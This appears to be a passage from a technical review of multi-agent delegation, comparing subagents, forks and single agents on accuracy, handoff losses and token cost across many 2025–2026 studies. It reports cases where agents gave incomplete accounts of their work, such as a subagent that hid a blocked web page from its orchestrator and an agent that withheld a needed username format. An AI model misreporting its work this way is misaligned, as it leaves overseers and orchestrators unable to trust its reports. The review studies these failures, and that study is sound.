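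Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) and found that the loss was smaller but still present. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. These losses can only be compared safely within this study, because GPT-4o's scores in Laban and Hayashi's version work out to a larger loss of about 0.28.

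Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own replies were to blame. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average. That small average hides large changes in both directions:

- On tasks that required calls to other programs, scores rose by 0.223.
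- On coding tasks they fell by 0.133.
- Among answers scored simply as right or wrong, the edit rescued 51% of the failures and spoiled 15% of the successes.

In a smaller check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited history did much better than a plain second attempt, but some of the rescues may still be luck, since a second attempt can succeed without any edit. Length didn't explain the benefit, because repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply gave almost the same gain as using it once. The content of the original replies mattered, and in coding it was often worth keeping.

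Training may remove more of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a request given gradually over a conversation as they would answer the complete request, and recovered 92 to 100% of the models' single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do the tasks but fail to work out what the user means. If they are right, a fresh context helps only as far as the brief makes the user's meaning clear.

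### How much newer models gain

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of short contexts in *You don't need long context*. They tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of long tasks, either letting the conversation grow or compacting it whenever it approached a limit, which ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

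On two of the benchmarks, the harness discarded the conversation after every action and started the next context with only the task and a written summary of the current state.

| Model and benchmark | Whole history kept | New context after each action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
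| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so GPT 5.6 Sol's loss there amounts to three tasks. Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary, and the results show that agents can manage with very little memory. The results give much less support to the idea that a short memory makes a strong model more accurate, since the stronger model scored slightly lower with one in both tests.

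The effect may be small partly because most of these tasks never produced a context long enough for much context rot to set in. When GPT 5.6 Sol kept its whole history, its median run peaked at 17,000 to 18,000 tokens, although the longest reached 173,000.

On seven benchmarks of questions about long texts, Belcak and colleagues compared models that received the whole text with agents that could read parts of it from files. With Opus 4.5, the agents scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than the model given the whole text. With GPT 5.6 Sol, they scored 1 to 31 points higher. The shorter context doesn't account for all of the gains, because the agents could also use command-line tools to search and process the text. Still, for current models, delegating the reading of a large amount of text seems more likely to help than delegating a task of a few dozen steps.

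### Keeping only the result

Two designs apply this idea. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced the recursive language model, which never reads a long input directly. The input is stored in a programming environment, and the model writes code that cuts it into chunks, sends each chunk to a new model call and collects the answers. Only what the code returns enters the main context. Ehrlich and Blackman object that the model must write this code correctly every time, so in Volt the model supplies only a prompt and an output format, and the harness runs the loop.

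On OOLONG, the classifying and counting benchmark used to evaluate Volt, Claude Opus 4.6's scores without tools fell steeply beyond 65,000 tokens and were below 20 at the greatest lengths. With a million tokens of input, the model scored 51 points higher in Volt than without tools, and 47 points higher in Claude Code, which lets the model decide how to divide the text. Most of the gain therefore came from processing the text in parts with tools, and little from the specific method. The task suits this approach unusually well because each item can be classified without reading the others and a program can do the counting.

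In context folding, the agent does a subtask in a separate context and keeps only a summary. Xia and colleagues tested a version called FoldAgent, in which the main agent decides when to start a subagent. They compared it with six ways of summarizing or deleting old context. With Qwen3.5, FoldAgent was the best of the seven methods, raising average accuracy on three search benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%. With GLM-4.7 it was the worst, though it still raised accuracy from 51.8% to 57.5%. Xia and colleagues infer that subagents are worth using with models that are already good at acting as agents.

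The gain came with much more searching. On BrowseComp, FoldAgent raised Qwen3.5's tool calls per question from 22 to 57, and the share of runs in which the model gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer fell from 53% to 6%. Clearing away the failed attempts seems to have kept the agent working, and the extra work found more answers. But on benchmarks where the models seldom quit early, running a plain agent several times independently and discarding the uncertain runs matched or beat the context-management methods at the same number of tool calls.

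### A million steps without an error

The designs so far mainly protect each step from a cluttered context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined fresh contexts with a check on every step. It used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A single model that writes out the whole solution usually fails beyond five or six disks.

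Each instance made one move. Its context contained the rules, a correct strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it had to output the next move and the resulting position. The harness ran several instances on the same step and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each instance is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

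pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model gets 99% of steps right and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, about one step in a million goes wrong. The chance of finishing this puzzle would then be only 34%, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs need few additional votes per step. In the actual run, the small model GPT-4.1 mini made an error on roughly one step in a thousand, and a lead of three was enough for the system to complete all the moves correctly.

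Small steps keep the computation needed for voting manageable. Two instances will usually agree on a single move but rarely produce the same list of a thousand moves, so the system needs far more attempts at the longer task before any answer gets ahead. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99% reliability per step, blocks of 100 moves require about 2.7 times as much computation as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 moves require about 23,000 times as much.

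Fresh contexts alone would not have been enough, because at one error per thousand steps, an unchecked run would have contained about a thousand errors. The short contexts kept the error rate steady as the puzzle got larger, and they allowed votes that took little compute and didn't share a history containing errors. This may be why voting helped so much here but only marginally in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, whose models kept their own earlier answers in context.

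Voting fails when separate instances make the same mistake. The harness discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, but a few steps remained unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. A fresh context removes errors that come from the history, but not errors that the model's weights produce whenever it reads a particular input.

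### The reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning

The same distinction applies to reviews. Anthropic recommends having a fresh subagent check finished code before anyone commits it. The reviewer's context doesn't include the approaches that the coding agent rejected or the assumptions it made, so the reviewer can't inherit them. If the coding agent decided early on that a user's name is never empty, its context contains that decision and perhaps several later steps that rely on it. A fresh reviewer has only the code, and may well check what happens when the name is empty.

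Anthropic offers this as practical advice and gives no measurements. The experiments above lend it some indirect support. Laban and Hayashi's models held on to their early answers, and Li and colleagues improved many final answers by deleting the model's earlier replies. But those models were completing tasks, not looking for faults in finished work. A direct test would plant known faults in a set of programs and give each program to two reviewers that run on the same model, one with the author's full history and one with only the code and the requirements. It would also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer without the history may report a deliberate choice as a mistake.

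The benefit is probably only partial when the author and reviewer run on the same model, because they share its weights. On some Hanoi steps, fresh instances of one model repeatedly voted for wrong answers, which shows that they can fail in the same place. A different model, or a non-model check such as running the program, would be more independent.

### Steps that can be separated and checked

The Tower of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for short-lived instances because the position of the disks contains everything about the past that the next move depends on, and it fits in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and their million-step result concerns only execution. Their method also requires that a correct answer to each step be likely and that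 no wrong answer be more likely, because otherwise taking more votes on a step makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

Many tasks have no such compact state. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent that observes a long series of coin tosses and may later have to report any one of them. No summary of fixed length can hold them all. They suggest storing the full record outside the context and letting the agent look things up, which works if the agent can tell that it needs to look. In a software project, the files show what the code does but often not why someone chose that design, and a subagent that doesn't know there was a reason won't know to search for it. Anthropic therefore advises against delegating a chain of work in which the second step needs the full output of the first and the third needs both.

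Subtasks vary just as much in how easily their results can be checked. A test suite can confirm that a login form accepts the right password, and a harness can compare two Hanoi moves character by character. But two good summaries of the same document won't match word for word, and an orchestrator that reads only a subagent's confident report often can't tell whether the subagent overlooked something. In such cases, the 91% in the table above falls toward the 58%, or lower.

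The table also leaves out errors that the boundaries introduce. Suppose each of the ten briefs has a 2% chance of omitting something essential, and the check on the block misses the omission. The chance that all ten briefs are adequate is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the chance that the whole job succeeds drops from 91% to about 75%.

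## What is lost in the brief and in the report

The 2% chance of a faulty brief in the last calculation was an assumption. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost in handoffs in practice by comparing a single agent with an orchestrator and its subagents on questions that take only a few web searches to answer.

### The same searches with and without subagents

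Each question asked for several separate facts: the publication years of five books, the ages of the people who won a particular Nobel Prize, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the launch years of four products. Some questions covered 2021 or earlier, so the models could have learned the answers in training. The rest covered 2025 and 2026, after the models' training data ended.

Four models answered the questions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen3 model. Each worked in four set-ups:

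- With no tools, the model answered from memory.
- As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages.
- With forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to a fresh subagent that could search.
- With optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer an item from memory.

The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model, and the orchestrator saw only each subagent's final answer. The averages across models and datasets were:

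| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts newer than the model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Counting each model, dataset and period separately gives 32 comparisons with the single agent. Optional delegation did worse in 22 of them and better in 7. Forced delegation did worse in 21 and better in 10. GPT-5 had the largest loss, on growth rates for 2025, where its accuracy fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Qwen, by contrast, did poorly as a single agent on most of the questions, and forced delegation improved its accuracy in six of its eight comparisons.

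Four or five short searches probably don't fill a context enough to cause much context rot, so a fresh context had little benefit, even though the items in a question don't depend on one another and should suit delegation. A single agent could also use fewer searches on easy books and more on a hard one, while each subagent had only two. However, the orchestrator could send a second subagent, and delegation allowed twice as many searches in total. All four models date from 2025, so the size of the loss may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

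### False details in the brief

The briefs explain part of the loss on newer facts. Web access doesn't explain it, because both the single agent and the subagents could search. The question about books asked for the release year "for each of the following" and listed titles without saying they were books. GPT-5 usually added the type of work when it wrote a brief. With forced delegation, the type it added was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for books from 2026.

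One of the 2026 books was *The Night We Met*, a novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 wrote a brief asking for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly reported the song's year, 2015, so the answer to the user's question was wrong. *The Calamity Club* is another 2026 novel, but GPT-5 briefed a subagent to find a film of that name. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results. The subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that as its answer.

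Single agents made false assumptions too, but less often. When GPT-5 searched for the 2026 books itself and named a type of work, the type was correct 63% of the time. A single agent also has a better chance of recovering when a search for a song turns up a novel, because it can check the user's list, which is still in its context but not in a subagent's.

Forbidding additions to the brief would remove some useful ones, such as naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped a subagent find the right book. A less restrictive option, which Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test, is to send the user's original question along with the brief, as AOrchestra did on GAIA.

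### Details that never reach the brief

Omissions are harder to count than false statements, because someone has to know what the brief should have contained. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports an omission that a program can search for. In this benchmark, a model builds an AI agent for a simulated business. The orchestrator interviews the customer and then briefs a coding subagent, which starts a new conversation for every call. Three of the seven tasks involve documents, which arrive in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator's instructions include that name, but the subagent learns it only if the orchestrator puts it in a brief.

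The name never reached the subagent in 29 of 292 builds (about 10%). All 29 were among the 126 builds that handled documents, where the rate was 23%. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 was building an agent to review contracts and wrote in its brief, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote a program that looked for the text under three other names and never found the contract. Contract-review builds scored 0.18 on average when the name was missing and 0.44 when it wasn't.

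Stronger models lost the name less often. Each model had 18 builds with documents:

| Model | Builds in which the name never reached the subagent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also did the same tasks in Claude Code or Codex, where one agent read the specification and wrote the code. The agent read the documents in all of those builds.

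An exact field name is fairly easy to copy into a brief, so the zeros for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 don't show that these models also pass on a customer's less precise wishes. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that such losses help explain why Opus 5's best score was higher in Claude Code (59.1%) than in their own harness (55.7%). The gap is weak evidence for this, since Opus 5 did better in their harness when neither setup included instructions to test and improve its work.

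*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company where missing information also caused failures. The company has 11 agents in six departments, and each agent can use only the tools for its role. These agents aren't fresh-context subagents, because they keep their memory throughout a task and message one another as colleagues, but they too know only what other agents pass on.

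Some agents never handed over work that belonged to another department. Others left out information the recipient needed. In one case, an agent asked the agent responsible for the company's help articles to publish an article but didn't include the text. The recipient asked for it, but the run ended without an answer. One developer agent asked a tester to edit a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that didn't exist yet, then created the branch but never repeated the request.

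On workflows with three parts, agents got the first part right 77.3% of the time, the first two 61.4% of the time, and all three 24.5% of the time. If every part were as hard as the first and errors were independent, agents would have completed 46% of the workflows, so the last part was especially difficult. Handoffs explain only some of that difficulty. The last part often involved sending emails and creating calendar events, and agents made ordinary mistakes there, such as entering an email address instead of the calendar's name.

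### Choices that no brief mentions

Subagents can also produce incompatible work even when their briefs contain no errors. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued this in his June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*.

His example was a clone of the game Flappy Bird. Suppose one subagent makes the background and another makes the bird. Every action settles some question that the instructions left open, such as the drawing style, the size of objects or how fast things move. Neither subagent can see the other's choices, so the bird may not suit the background even though each satisfies its brief. Giving both subagents the original request doesn't solve this, because the request leaves the same questions open.

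Yan concluded that agents need to share their full working records, and that developers should normally use one agent that works through the steps in order and compacts its context when a job gets very long. He made a partial exception for Claude Code, whose subagents at that time usually answered questions and didn't write code in parallel with the main agent. He was still arguing for this approach in September 2025. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with him, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone.

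The argument applies when one subagent's choices constrain another's, as they often do when two subagents write parts of the same program, but not when they look up the publication years of different books. An orchestrator can settle some of these choices in advance, for instance by specifying the drawing style in both briefs, but only if it foresees the conflict. It can also run the subagents one after the other and let the second read the first one's files.

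Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some evidence for the problem. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing files. So newer models handle such conflicts better than Yan's essay would suggest, although every group's game was poor. These agents were also equals who shared a forum, whereas subagents that receive separate briefs may have no way to talk to each other.

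### Failures that never reach the report

Information also gets lost when a subagent reports back. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a run in which one agent had the required format for a username but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the supervisor's logins kept failing.

They call this information withholding. It is one of 14 kinds of failure they identified by reading 150 records of agents at work. They sorted the 14 into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents (poor coordination), and the checking of results. A model then labeled 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. In 15.7% of them agents repeated steps, in 12.4% they failed to recognize that the task was complete, in 11.8% they didn't follow the task's requirements, and in 2.8% they lost earlier context.

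These figures describe older systems, many of which ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o and had agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. They may also undercount omissions, because a fact that no agent mentions leaves little trace in the record. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification for agents that serve different people, concludes that repeated steps and lost conversation history don't arise when each agent has its own context. The searches in Stojanovska and colleagues' study suggest that separate contexts can cause a different kind of repetition, in which the orchestrator delegates work that has already failed.

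In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, but the subagent didn't mention this in its report. The orchestrator then sent further requests that ran into the same block.

Blocked pages were common in every set-up. Single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Single agents averaged about 76% over all the questions, so blocked pages seem to have lowered their accuracy only slightly. With delegation, accuracy was about 17 points lower on the affected items than overall. This comparison is rough, because different set-ups ran into blocks on different items. A stricter test would block the same pages for every set-up.

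Stojanovska and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A single agent sees the error message and can try another source, but an orchestrator sees only the subagent's answer, which can look the same whether it came from a good page or was guessed after three failures.

### Deciding whether to believe a report

A correct report helps only if the orchestrator uses it. In one run, a gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator dated it to 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong. Such cases were rare. Orchestrators questioned or rejected about 3% of all reports but well under 1% of the correct ones, so the reports they openly doubted were usually incorrect.

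The orchestrators were much less discerning about which subtasks they repeated. They sent a subtask out again about as often when the first answer was right as when it was wrong. On older facts, they repeated 6.6% of all subtasks and 6.4% of those that a subagent had already answered correctly. On newer facts, the figures were 8.6% and 8.8%. GPT-5 repeated subtasks most often, up to 54% of them on the older growth rates.

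Anthropic tested a harder version of the problem, in which one source gives false information. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict a true one. At higher rates of false reports, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing decisions fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

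The better models could catch the liar because the scouts' reports partly overlapped. An orchestrator that gives every subagent a different subtask has no overlapping reports to compare. It could assign some subtasks twice, which would take more compute, but two subagents running on the same model may make the same mistake.

In another of Anthropic's tests, every agent was honest but held only some of the facts. Groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four shared favored the worse option, and the facts that made the other one better were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

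An orchestrator that received every fact would be in the same position as that single agent. But a subagent may not recognize that a fact it found is decisive, and may leave it out of a short report. Suppose three subagents each check one aspect of a company that a client may buy, and one comes across a lawsuit while reviewing the accounts. If its brief covered only whether the accounts balance, its report may not mention the lawsuit. Asking subagents to report anything unexpected might help, though Anthropic's test didn't include such a request.

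### Notes, files and forks

The obvious remedy for unreported failures is to require subagents to report them. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to list every page they couldn't open, then repeated the questions about growth rates in 2025.

| Model and set-up | Original instructions | Told to report blocked pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
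| GPT-OSS, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 improved but stayed far below its single-agent score of 0.89, and gpt-oss got worse. Each result covers only 30 questions, so either change, at 8 or 9 points, could be due to chance. A separate instruction not to repeat searches also had little effect.

Templates, which require a handoff to cover fixed headings, have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested agents that took over unfinished work. When they received the state of the work in structured form, their accounts of which actions were complete improved by 10 percentage points. On tasks involving files, they met 38.9% of the requirements for describing test results, up from 12.6%, but still missed most of them.

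Giving an agent a better account of earlier work doesn't guarantee that it will do better work itself. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), a coding agent took over a task that another agent had left partway through. It received the code alone, the code and a full record of the first agent's steps, or the code and one of two kinds of notes. The table gives the share of tasks solved when both agents ran on a Qwen model.

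| When the first agent stopped | Runs | Code only | Full record | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After its first edit | 75 | 49.3% | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| After its first test result | 75 | 48.0% | 56.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| After its first edit following a failure | 31 | 35.5% | 48.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

Notes seem to help more once the first agent has learned something from a test, although the largest gain in the table is only four tasks. Structured notes did no better overall than an ordinary summary. The full record did slightly better than either after a test result, but it made the new agent's starting context much longer.

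Rewording a strict rule can weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied restrictions that should stop a process, such as a missing approval. The restriction stayed in force in 100% of cases when the next agent received it directly, but in only 65.8% when a summary left the unresolved approval for someone further down the line to handle. The experiment weakened the restrictions on purpose, so it measures the harm from such summaries, not how often orchestrators write them. An orchestrator can avoid the risk by copying rules into the brief word for word.

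A file can give a subagent the exact wording without the orchestrator having to copy it. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their coding subagent the specification as a file, which should keep the field name from being lost, but they haven't measured the effect. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to turn mathematics into computer-checked proofs, the orchestrator can attach notes to a brief, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples, so that a new subagent doesn't try to prove them.

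*AgentGA* (2026) tests inherited files in repeated attempts at data-science competitions and compares the results with those of human entrants. A single agent in one long conversation beat 61.2% of the humans on average. Several rounds of fresh conversations that inherited nothing beat 65.8%, and fresh conversations that inherited the files of earlier attempts beat 71.1%. The gain from the files is less certain than the overall trend. The system also used the results of earlier attempts to choose which ones to build on, which an orchestrator that delegates a subtask once can't do.

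A fork needs little briefing, but it inherits outdated conclusions with the rest of the conversation. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, measured this risk with small Qwen3 models on tasks such as adding up amounts. Every subagent received enough evidence to work out the answer. Some also received the orchestrator's correct conclusion, and others received that conclusion plus 32 copies of the earlier conclusion it had replaced.

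| Model size (billions of parameters) | Evidence only | With the correct conclusion | With the correct conclusion and 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| 14 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The outdated conclusions barely affected the three larger models, so a fork was nearly as good for them as a perfect selection. The 1.7-billion-parameter model would have done better starting fresh. The perfect selection is an upper limit because the researchers made it knowing which conclusion was right. A real orchestrator has to make the selection itself, and in AOrchestra's small test its selection raised accuracy by only four questions in 50.

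Hu and Ramachandran then removed the correct conclusion, leaving only the evidence and the outdated conclusion. All the models they tested this way, which had up to 8 billion parameters, now followed the outdated conclusion in 69 to 97% of cases, even though the evidence contradicted it. Much larger models that reason before answering may do so less often. Still, the result suggests why a false detail can do more harm in a brief than in a fork. The brief may contain only the mistake, without the correction that may be in the fork's history.

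There is no equally simple option for the report. Returning a subagent's full record would show the orchestrator every blocked page and failed search, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out.

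## When delegation is worth its cost

The harness resends an agent's whole context to the model for every output, so most of what the agent reads on a long job is text it has already read. Delegation reduces this rereading but has its own drawbacks.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a job consists of five subtasks of ten turns each, and every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context. A single agent reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 100,000 on the fiftieth. Over the whole job it reads

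2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

If five subagents do one subtask each, no context grows beyond 20,000 tokens, and together they read

5 × 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 550,000 tokens

The single agent reads more because it works on the fifth subtask with 80,000 tokens from the first four still in its context.

This assumes that the subtasks have nothing in common. Suppose instead that an agent must spend *d* turns learning how the program is organized before it can do any of them. The single agent does this once, but each fresh subagent has to repeat it.

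| Turns of background (*d*) | One agent | Five fresh subagents | Five forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 million tokens | 0.55 million | 0.55 million |
| 10 | 3.66 million | 2.10 million | 1.66 million |
| 22 | 5.26 million | 5.28 million | 3.26 million |
| 40 | 8.19 million | 12.75 million | 6.19 million |

Fresh subagents lose their advantage at about 22 turns of background. For *k* subtasks of *n* turns each, the two totals are equal when

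d(d + 1) = k n²

so the break-even point is roughly n√k. For a fixed amount of work, a few long subtasks leave room for more shared background than many short ones do.

In the last column, the orchestrator learns the background itself and then starts five forks. Each fork rereads the background but none of the other forks' work, so forking saves two million tokens in this example, regardless of the background's length.

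### Cached input, the orchestrator and waiting time

The count gives every token the same weight, but providers store their computation on text a model has just read and charge less for reusing it. Suppose rereading stored text costs a tenth as much as reading new text. With no shared background, the single agent's reading then costs as much as 345,000 new tokens, and the five subagents' reading costs as much as 145,000. The subagents' advantage shrinks from 4.6 times to 2.4 times, and the break-even point falls from 22 turns of background to 15. A fresh context also can't reuse what the provider stored for the orchestrator's conversation. As *SmoothAgent* points out, the system has to process the new context from the start, which delays the first word of output.

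The tokens already in the orchestrator's conversation can matter more than either total. If that conversation holds 50,000 tokens and the orchestrator does the fifty turns itself, it rereads them fifty times, which adds 2.5 million tokens. If it starts all five subagents in one turn and reads their reports in the next, it rereads the conversation only twice. Every further exchange with a subagent requires another reading, so an orchestrator that keeps asking for progress can cancel the saving.

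Multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent, even though five subagents working at once could in principle finish in the time one agent needs for ten turns. Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* says this is because they do so much more computation, and it puts their token use at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on equivalent tasks.

This differs from the worked example, in which subagents read less, because the example held the amount of work fixed. In practice, subagents add work by repeating one another's background reading, exchanging messages, writing summaries and exploring things a single agent would have skipped.

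### What coding agents gain and pay

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on each of 354 programming tasks with subagents enabled and disabled, at a total cost of over $20,000. With subagents enabled, the three products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. They also took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

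The effect of delegation on results depended on the size of the task. A SWE-bench Verified task is to fix one problem in an existing program, often by changing a few dozen lines, while a LoopsBench task is a long series of connected changes that can run to tens of thousands of lines.

| Share of tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified, no subagents | With subagents | LoopsBench, no subagents | With subagents |
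|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71% | 71% | 21% | 25% |
| Claude Code | 83% | 59% | 7% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 59% | 25% | 25% |

Claude Code's gain on LoopsBench is four tasks, from a sample of only 28. Its loss on the small fixes is 24 tasks out of 100, too many to attribute to chance. However, Li and colleagues turned on a mode in which Claude Code writes a script that schedules several stages of subagents, so the loss shows the effect of using that mode on small repairs. An occasional search subagent would probably do much less harm.

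Parallel work can waste time, as it did in one case where Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild *seqtk*, a tool for processing genetic sequences. The orchestrator wrote the common code itself, and after 17.5 minutes it started 20 subagents to write the individual commands. It then waited for all of them, assuming that each had two hours. Two reported back before the deadline, and the harness stopped the other 18. Five of those had already saved usable files, but the orchestrator never combined or tested them. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

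Time limits also explain part of the overall result. The researchers counted 804 coordination failures, and in 154 of them an agent started so many subagents that it exhausted its budget. Looser limits might have prevented some of those failures, but they would have helped less with another 213, in which agents wrote to the same files or workspace at once.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), which proposes a rival design, found a similar pattern with newer models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With subagents, Codex solved the same share of tasks as without them, finished 1.34 times as fast and cost 2.9 times as much. Claude Code with subagents was slower, cost 1.5 times as much and solved slightly fewer tasks.

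In all these comparisons, the subagents ran on expensive models. In *Delegent* (2026), a frontier model delegated to a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, and solved at least as many coding tasks as it did alone. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, delegation cut the frontier model's cost from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, while the small model added about $0.10. On 694 search questions, the frontier model got 663 right both with and without delegation, and delegating cut its cost by 59%. Delegation added waiting time, which depended on the hardware that ran the small model. So delegation can save money even when it doesn't save tokens, if the subtasks are easy enough for a cheap model.

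### Dividing a fixed budget

Using more tokens can raise a score by itself, so a fair test of delegation has to hold the token budget constant. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements of agents on six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and total reasoning tokens. They tested 260 combinations in all, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

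| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | There is only one | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | They don't; a program joins their outputs | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | They debate as equals | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | Through an orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator and with one another | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

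The centralized arrangement, which is closest to subagent delegation, took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and had the same average success.

Kim and colleagues call the extra turns "overhead" and in places describe them as extra tokens, but their formula uses turns. They kept the token budgets equal, so more turns mean that each turn is shorter. They also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralized systems. That is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and nearly equal success rates, so the turn counts are safer to rely on.

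The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's research) | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% |
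| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% |

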